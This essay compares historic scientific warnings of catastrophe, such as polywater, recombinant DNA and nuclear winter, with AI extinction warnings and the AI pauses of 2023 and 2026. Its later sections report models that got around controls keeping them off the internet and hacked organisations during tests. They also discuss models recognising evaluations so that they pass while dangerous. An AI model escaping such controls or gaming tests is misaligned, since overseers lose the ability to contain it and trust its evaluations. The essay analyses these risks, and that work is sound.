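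Pooled judgment can reliably show what experts believe, how far they disagree and whether their views have changed. Anyone who saw how many AI researchers took the fear of extinction seriously in 2023 would have found it hard to dismiss as a fringe belief. But pooling cannot turn those beliefs into a measured probability. Nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction, so experts cannot learn from their errors as weather forecasters do when they see the next day's weather.

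Panels could partly test their members' judgment by also asking them to predict events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, such as whether a new model will evade a particular kind of monitoring in a test. If a panel kept doing badly on those questions, there would be little reason to trust its forecasts about whether people could control far more capable models. Doing well would be weaker evidence, because someone can be good at predicting next year's models and still be wrong about the larger question.

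## What gave a warning scientific standing

Editors and academy officials must choose which warnings to take up before anyone knows which are right. Biologists agreed to a moratorium within months of the first appeals about recombinant DNA, while Norbert Wiener's essay on machines that learn drew little more than a rebuttal. Six things might explain such differences: a stated mechanism, a calculation that others could repeat, the rank of the people who gave the warning, a narrow and affordable remedy, publicity, and the interests of the institution that had to respond. A fair test of these explanations must also include a warning that proved unfounded.

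### The warning about polywater

In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin described a strange liquid that formed when water vapour condensed in very thin tubes. According to Time's *Doubts about Polywater*, its supporters believed that it did not boil below 1,000°F (about 540°C) and only began to freeze at −40°. Others named it "polywater" because they thought its molecules had linked into a polymer. According to Distillations, J. D. Bernal, one of Britain's most celebrated scientists, told Deryagin it was the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century.

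In October 1969 *Nature* printed a letter from Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, who called polywater "the most dangerous material on earth" (quoted in Freethought Blogs' *The curious history of polywater*, 2021). The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film* explains his reasoning. Polywater seemed more stable than ordinary water, so a few escaped molecules might cause ordinary water to rearrange itself around them, until the Earth came to resemble Venus. Thirty years later, people feared that strangelets would spread in much the same way.

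Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* reports that Donahoe asked scientists to treat polywater "as the most deadly virus until its safety is established". This would have been easy, because the supply described in Time's *Unnatural Water* would have filled little more than a thimble. *Nature* printed several replies, including one from Bernal. Ellis Lippincott, a leading American polywater researcher, thought the danger slight but urged care. There seems to have been no formal inquiry, and the Pentagon kept funding research.

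Critics later pointed out that if polywater were the more stable form, all the water on Earth should have turned into it long ago. Richard Feynman joked that some animal would have evolved to live on the energy released by drinking water and excreting polywater.

Chemical tests ended the scare. Denis Rousseau, a 29-year-old sceptic, tested his own sweat and found that its spectrum, the pattern of light it absorbed, resembled polywater's. *Anomalous water*, in Physics Today, reported that Deryagin's group had found silicon or other contaminants in even the cleanest samples, and Deryagin eventually conceded that impurities explained the strange properties. Since there was no polywater to spread, nobody had to settle whether Donahoe's mechanism would have worked. Donahoe had drawn a reasonable conclusion from a discovery that leading journals had published, and following his advice for a few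 years would have been a very small burden.

### Six explanations and eight warnings

The table sets each warning against the six explanations. Some entries are matters of judgment. The last column lists what the warning led to.

| Warning | Mechanism | Calculation | High rank | Narrow, cheap remedy | Publicity | Institution stood to gain | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the atmosphere, 1942 | Yes | Yes, in secret | Yes | No | None | No | Secret inquiry and research |
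| AI, 1960 | Yes | No | Yes | None proposed | Some | No | Published rebuttal |
| Polywater, 1969 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Wide | No | Published replies |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly | Inquiry, research, new rules |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Wide | No | Research articles, inquiries |
| Colliders, 1999 | Yes | Only in replies | No | No | Wide | No | Inquiries, research articles |
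| AI, since 2023 | Yes | No, but some experiments | Yes | No | Wide | Mixed | Research articles, expert panels |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Some | Little at stake | Workshop, research, funding bans |

Every warning proposed a mechanism, so proposing one cannot explain why some did better than others. A warning may still need a mechanism to be published, since an editor has little reason to print a fear that nobody can explain.

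The warnings about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria gained scientific standing without a calculation. Calculations mattered more for how a warning was examined afterward. The 1985 committee on nuclear winter could check each number in the published estimate, while participants in the workshop on mirror bacteria had no such estimate and mostly exchanged opinions.

The **rank** of the person giving the warning explains more of the cases, but it doesn't explain Wiener or the colliders. Wiener was eminent, yet his warning drew a rebuttal. Magazine readers raised the alarm about Brookhaven's collider, and the laboratory appointed a panel. Rank may have mattered even there, because Frank Wilczek's published answer to the readers made strangelets sound respectable.

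An easy remedy seems to help a warning less in getting a hearing than in getting people to act. Academies studied nuclear winter even though Sagan wanted governments to dismantle most of their nuclear weapons, and an easy remedy did not help the warning about polywater. But the two warnings that most quickly changed what researchers could do, about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, both asked them to give up only a small and clearly defined set of experiments.

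Publicity did not determine whether a warning gained scientific standing. The physicists of 1942 investigated a danger that the public had never heard of, while the polywater warning gained little standing even though polywater was in newspapers around the world. Headlines probably did hurry Brookhaven into appointing its panel, however.

Institutional interests are a poor predictor of which warnings were seriously considered. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen signed a letter that delayed their own research, and the Department of Defense paid for a study that could have undermined its strategy. Interests may better explain how an inquiry ends, as Susan Wright argued about the relaxation of the rules on recombinant DNA research.

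The historian David Sepkoski suggests a seventh explanation in Rorotoko's *Catastrophic Thinking*. In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the air with dust, and Sagan's collaborators had worked on the climate modelling for that theory. Sepkoski thinks it and nuclear winter made each other more believable, among scientists as well as the public. This is plausible, and the asteroid was also some evidence that a darkened sky can cause extinctions. But the explanation doesn't apply to recombinant DNA or mirror bacteria, which had no such precedent.

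A combination of explanations fits the cases better than any single one. The warnings that gained most standing gave an institution a task it already knew how to do, such as rechecking a calculation, writing laboratory rules, reviewing a machine's safety or refusing a grant. Wiener asked people to use their imaginations, which is not a task a committee can carry out. However, this explanation was drawn from the same eight cases, so they cannot also be used to test it.

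### How scientists decide what counts as science

Opponents of a warning often argue that it isn't science at all. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave this kind of argument a name. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noted that philosophers had struggled to find any feature that separates science from everything else, yet editors and funders sort one from the other every day. By "boundary work" he meant the way scientists credit science with selected qualities so that some other activity falls outside it. He expected to find it on three occasions:

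- Scientists want authority over a subject that another profession claims.
- They want to expel a rival, and call him an amateur or a pseudoscientist.
- They want to keep control of their own research, and blame outsiders for its harmful uses.

One of his examples is phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, the philosopher William Hamilton challenged the phrenologist George Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on the theory. Combe replied that the experts could not judge it fairly because most had already expressed contempt for it. When Hamilton's measurements of the brain contradicted the theory, Combe said phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get a university chair.

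In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because it feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that universities did basic research, which had contributed very little to the problem. But when the panel argued for more money, it said that basic research was vital to America's technological lead. According to Gieryn, the panel moved the boundary between science and its uses to suit each argument.

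Both sides of the nuclear winter debate challenged each other's scientific standing in remarks that had no bearing on how much smoke a burning city produces. Kerry Emanuel wrote that the literature lacked scientific integrity, and Richard Turco dismissed a critic as a "stock investment consultant".

Gieryn describes how scientists argue, which doesn't show who is right. The Edinburgh anatomists were protecting their own authority, but they were also correct about phrenology. His account is also a poor predictor, because if scientists can redraw the boundary of science whenever it suits them, almost any outcome fits, including the acceptance of one alarming letter and the neglect of another.

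### Price's reputation trap

Huw Price, who criticised *Nature*'s 2023 editorial on AI, has studied what happens to an idea once scientists have put it outside the boundary of science. In 2012 he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the dangers they hoped to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". They decided that their planned centre in Cambridge could act as a "reputational counterweight", lending the university's name to neglected risks until somebody had examined them properly. Price explains the reasoning in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), using the example of cold fusion, which also has a chapter in Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*.

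Nuclear fusion normally requires temperatures like those inside a star. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a news conference that they had produced it at room temperature. They had loaded the metal palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. A year later John Maddox, the editor who had doubted nuclear winter, ran an editorial in *Nature* headed "Farewell (Not Fond) to Cold Fusion".

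Price argues that scientists then began to reason in a circle. They ignored new positive results because they knew cold fusion was pseudoscience, and they knew this because the early attempts had failed. Anyone who took a fresh look risked sharing the field's bad reputation, so few people did. He calls this a reputation trap. He thinks it is harmful when a wrongly dismissed idea would have been very valuable, as cheap clean energy would be, or concerns a possible catastrophe. In such cases he would give an idea serious attention if it had even a 5% chance of being right.

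There is good evidence that the trap exists. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said that people who had tried cold fusion research considered it "a career ender". His group started a new project after researchers funded by Google published a study of cold fusion in *Nature* in 2019. Google's reputation had made the subject safer to study. The study found no cold fusion, although the researchers had not managed to create the conditions that seemed most promising.

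None of this shows that cold fusion is real. The biologist Jerry Coyne objected in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Price had bet that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. Three physicists judged the bets in 2019, and he lost. He conceded that there was evidence that one of the inventors had been dishonest, but he still gave a Japanese company's claim to have a working device at least an 80% chance of being true. His argument for investigating cold fusion requires only a 5% chance that it is real, and his record suggests that someone who spends ten years among a theory's supporters can end up far too confident in it. He has continued to argue that science treated the field badly, most recently in the preprint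 *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025).

A more general objection is that the filter Price wants to loosen keeps out a great deal of error. He agrees that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Suppose scientists hear 1,000 unlikely warnings, one of which is true. A strict filter that stops 99% of the false warnings and has a 20% chance of stopping the true one lets through about 10 false alarms. A looser filter that stops 90% of the false warnings and has a 5% chance of stopping the true one lets through about 100. Loosening the filter therefore raises the chance of catching the real danger by 15 percentage points, but scientists have to investigate about 90 more false alarms.

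If each investigation costs $1 million, the total is $90 million, which is cheap if the danger could kill a large share of humanity. If each false alarm leads to a moratorium on a useful field, the loss is far greater. The objection is thus much stronger against acting on unlikely warnings than against checking them. Checking also takes up specialists' limited time, and the public may stop listening after enough false alarms.

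Price also wants scientists to stop using words such as "crank" and "crackpot", which attack a person instead of an argument. Scientists would lose almost nothing by dropping these words, and critics could still say exactly what is wrong with a claim.

### The prophets of doom

In the 1970s the usual insult was "prophet of doom". *Raising the Alarm* (Henderson, 2014), a history dissertation, studied a group of powerful American scientists who used it against colleagues in the environmental movement. They included Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, Frank Press, who later led the Academy, and S. Fred Singer, who would go on to attack the theory of nuclear winter. They thought that scientists who campaigned for policies were damaging the profession's credibility, and that those who predicted doom were exploiting public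 fear and playing down what they didn't know.

Even these men let their institutions issue or publish warnings of catastrophe. Handler's Academy sponsored the recombinant DNA letter, Abelson's journal printed both that letter and the nuclear winter paper, and Press chaired the National Research Council when it found a "clear possibility" of severe effects from nuclear war. Henderson's explanation is that they wanted other scientists to check a claim before the public heard it. The DNA letter had gone through the Academy's review, while Sagan's *Parade* article came out before the paper behind it.

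Scientists can also be prosecuted for reassuring people. Henderson recalls that in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over their advice before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

### Did nuclear winter cost Sagan his place in the Academy?

Sagan is the usual example of a scientist who was punished for speaking out. In 1992 he was among the 60 or so candidates with the most votes in the National Academy of Sciences' postal ballot. Members normally accept those candidates without discussion at the annual meeting. Diamond (1997) reports in *Kinship With The Stars* that this time they held a special vote on Sagan and rejected him. Members are supposed to keep elections secret, but some were angry enough to tell the press.

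There is some evidence that nuclear winter was a cause. *Carl Sagan* (Morrison, 2014), the Academy's own memoir of him, says that the public disputes over nuclear winter "made him many enemies" and that he was a controversial political figure by the end of the 1980s. Smithsonian magazine reports that some scientists resented his use of his fame for advocacy. The timing also fits, because the vote came a year after his failed prediction about Kuwait's oil fires.

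Carl Sagan's troubles began long before nuclear winter. Harvard told him he would not get tenure, and he left for Cornell in 1968. Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* attributes both this and his later rejection by the National Academy of Sciences largely to his public profile. In *Popular & Pilloried*, the physicist Gregory Benford writes that the Academy's astronomers voted for Sagan, while members from other fields, notably particle physicists, voted against him. Benford says some disliked his public persona, called him arrogant or thought his research not good enough, but he doesn't mention nuclear winter.

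The complaint about Sagan's research is hard to assess. Morrison, a former student of his, credits him with more than 300 papers but says he usually left the details to others. Skeptic's *Carl Sagan and the Science of Biography* compared his record with those of four eminent scientists because there were no figures for the average Academy member, so it can't show whether he met the usual standard.

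The Academy did not shun people for working on nuclear winter. Three of the scientists behind the original papers sat on its 1985 committee. Its Institute of Medicine published a chapter by Sagan in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (Sagan, 1986). In 1994 the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal for popularising science as well as for his research.

The most likely explanation is that many members disliked Sagan's celebrity and that nuclear winter added to it. Where he published may have mattered as much as what he wrote. *Complicating the Story of Popular Science*, a study of the British biologist John Maynard Smith, cites historical work showing that most scientists welcomed serious popular writing and mainly derided colleagues who wrote for the daily press. *Parade*, where Sagan wrote about nuclear winter, came with the Sunday newspaper. Without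 a record of why members voted as they did, nobody can say whether he would have been elected if he had never written about nuclear war.

Some scientists warned of catastrophe and were evidently not shunned for it. Paul Berg, who organised the recombinant DNA letter, later won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Paul Crutzen, who first saw the importance of smoke from a nuclear war, won one in 1995. Both prizes were for other work.

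### The trouble with famous cases

All eight warnings in the table are well known, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. Historians can find little trace of letters that editors rejected or readers ignored. Even polywater is remembered mainly because so many good scientists were wrong about it.

Choosing famous cases can also create patterns that aren't real. Imagine 100 warnings. Half come from eminent people, half get wide publicity, and the two are unrelated, so 25 have both advantages, 25 have only eminence, 25 have only publicity and 25 have neither. Suppose the 75 with at least one advantage become famous. Among those, all 25 from people of low rank have wide publicity, compared with half of the 50 from eminent people. A historian who studied only the famous cases might conclude that publicity makes up for low rank in winning over scientists, although the pattern would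 come entirely from how the cases were chosen. The table shows the same pattern. Its two warnings from people of low rank, about polywater and colliders, both had wide publicity.

A better study would search several decades of a few journals for every letter and article that warned of a disaster, including the forgotten ones, and follow what happened to each. It would still miss the warnings that editors rejected, unless the journals opened their files.

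## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

People who want AI companies to slow down often cite the biologists of 1974, who paused some of their own experiments before anyone had been harmed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers to humanity, published an open letter asking for a similar pause.

### The pause letters of 1974 and 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI and Google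 did not sign.

| | 1974 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Eleven biologists, including the two who had made the technique work | More than 1,100 technologists, researchers and others |
| What was to stop | Two defined types of experiment | Training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long | Until a meeting early in 1975 | At least six months |
| Who could comply | A few laboratories, most of them with public funding | Rival companies with private money |
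| What happened | Researchers observed the pause | Companies kept going |

The 2023 request was much harder to apply. A biologist could tell from the 1974 definitions whether a planned experiment had to wait, but a company can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it. The pause would also have cost far more, since it covered the companies' next main products. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (2023), a journalist who reported from Asilomar in 1975 compared the two letters and pointed out that private companies are harder to regulate than academic laboratories. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the letter made governments treat AI with more urgency, but the companies kept accelerating.

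The people who signed a later statement were more like those who signed in 1974. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research, but did not ask anyone to stop. Their reason was that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

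### What a six-week delay achieves

Some companies did pause training that summer. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath (2026) that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

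In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, though no incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. New shareholders make a delay more costly but also give a company more reason to look responsible.

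Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues, whereas in 1974 the biologists stopped the experiments.

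The 14-day wait would do more, if Anthropic kept to it. Lifland estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The 60-day figure in the title is the shortest waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They also note that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", which none of these measures would provide.

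The length of a pause doesn't fully measure its usefulness, because six weeks may be enough to fix a particular security weakness. But outsiders can't easily tell how Anthropic uses the time. A reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the LessWrong forum, asked whether the company had just finished one stage of training and moved its computers to the next. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither could check, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a pause that others could verify.

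Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 km/h, when Amodei should stop the car. Amodei considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

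Another LessWrong commenter put numbers on this reasoning. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's. By its own estimates, stopping alone would raise the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%. The arithmetic is right, but every company that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. By contrast, a biologist who stopped in 1974 removed one laboratory's share of the danger.

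Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, since he thinks the risk will stay high without many years of extra time. The 1974 pause needed no treaty and gave no protection against the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, so it is a poor model for an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

### Who gains from the warning?

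Critics accuse AI companies of playing up the danger of their technology, whereas particle physicists had reason to play down the danger of their colliders. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives decided in 1953 to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to possible future risks.

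This dispute became much louder in September 2026. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher still at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

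On the same day Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and did not think the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance that AI would be powerful enough within a year to overthrow the government. This is an estimate of AI's capability, not of the chance that it will overthrow the government.

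Philip Ball, the science writer who doubted Pearl Buck's interview with Arthur Compton, argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the industry had imposed the story of extinction, and that journalists had assumed the people who build AI must know best. He thinks the real counter-argument is about how the industry has framed the subject, not about probabilities.

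Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had made a related complaint about the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. In *No need to wait for the future* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023), they urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on present problems. By October 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026), they argued that if companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. This demand is reasonable whether or not the warnings are true.

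The charge of hype fits some warnings better than others. A company may attract investors by describing its product as immensely powerful, but it gains little from claims that it is handling that power recklessly. Coxon and Christiano were warning of recklessness, and Coxon gave up his job to do so.

Sincere people can still share a mistake, and Ball thinks the technology companies have come to believe their own myth. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If so, its staff were probably more worried about AI than the average researcher before they joined, and agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

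The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society could judge independently how capable the models were, but not whether anyone could control them. Ball's argument doesn't settle that question either, since a story that suits an industry can still be true. Economists and computer scientists with no stake in an AI company could at least check Christiano's main reason for alarm. He expects that once AI can do AI research by itself, each improvement will lead to more and better automated researchers, which will make further improvements. He calls the existing evidence on the strength of this loop very uncertain.

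### What the incidents of 2026 show

Nuclear winter researchers had no nuclear war to observe and could not create even a small one to test their predictions. AI researchers can experiment on real systems, and since July 2026 they have also had a public record of some systems going wrong outside the laboratory.

That month OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into computers belonging to Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and got around the controls keeping them off the internet. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked into three organisations during tests that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that people had disabled some of the safeguards in both companies' cases.

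Judged against the conditions for the disaster that Bengio and colleagues described, the break-ins are good evidence of skill and some persistence. They are weak evidence of a harmful goal, because the models were carrying out hacking tasks that testers had set. They also don't show that a model could stop its developers from intervening, since both companies later investigated and paused some training.

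The journalist who had covered Asilomar argued in 2023 that AI could cause extinction only if it became conscious and acted in its own interests. The break-ins make that doubtful, because the models overrode restrictions to complete a task someone else had set. Similarly, the bottle factory in Wiener's example ruined its owner by following instructions.

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that these had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be an easier place to start than alignment. That is sensible advice, but the incidents are still relevant to loss of control, because security has to hold if a model's goals turn out to be wrong, and here it failed through ordinary human error. Anthropic at first blamed its operations more than its models, but after finding a fourth case it put more weight on the models'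 recklessness.

AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays that let physicists put an upper limit on the risk from colliders, and its own short history supports only a weak limit. If companies had released 20 generations of leading models without a catastrophe, the 3/*n* rule would put the risk from one more generation below about 15%. Even that limit assumes that the next generation is no more dangerous than the earlier ones, but companies are trying to make it more capable.

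Experiments may also become less informative. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models now recognise tests so well that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave without human control. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and safe models always pass the test. If dangerous models recognise the test and always pass too, a model that passes still has a one in ten chance of being dangerous.

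- If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%.
- If dangerous models recognise the test and 90% of them pass, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

A failure would still be informative, so "almost nothing" is too strong. If a model misbehaves even when it suspects it is being watched, that is good reason to worry. But developers mainly want tests to show when a model is safe, and for that purpose the researcher's objection is serious. The laboratory animals that received recombinant bacteria could not change their response to please the experimenters. Amodei hopes that developers can look inside models to see what they are doing. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call the need for better ways of measuring AI safety urgent.

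### Can an inquiry finish in time?

| Procedure | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Vote at the Gordon conference to the letter on recombinant DNA | 13 months |
| The same vote to the NIH guidelines | About 3 years |
| Request for the first American study of nuclear winter to its findings | Nearly 2 years |
| SCOPE's international study of nuclear war | 3 years |
| Congress's request for a new nuclear war review to the report | More than 4 years |
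| First release of the insecure-code experiment to publication in *Nature* | 11 months |

The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society were alarmed by three months of progress. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded his November proposals, that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that is right, a study that took as long as the first one on nuclear winter would finish after the event it was meant to assess.

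Such forecasts may be wrong. Christiano's own forecast ranges from several months to several years. In 2023 the journalist from Asilomar thought that AI, like genetics, would prove more complicated than people expected, which would leave "some time to consider our options". Little of the progress since then supports that view, though progress could still slow down.

The biologists were slow too, but their pause lasted until they had met and agreed on rules. The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and even the six-month pause requested in 2023 would have been too short for any inquiry in the table.

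Academies could still do some of the work in advance. They could decide how large a risk of killing everyone is acceptable, the question Adrian Kent wanted answered before anyone built a collider, and they could choose a baseline scenario for loss of control. Neither task depends on the latest model. Evidence about particular systems has to arrive much faster, because an academy that relied on published papers would often be assessing models that companies had already replaced. That evidence might come from the independent evaluators with "employee-like access" whom Amodei wants every leading company to admit. Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.
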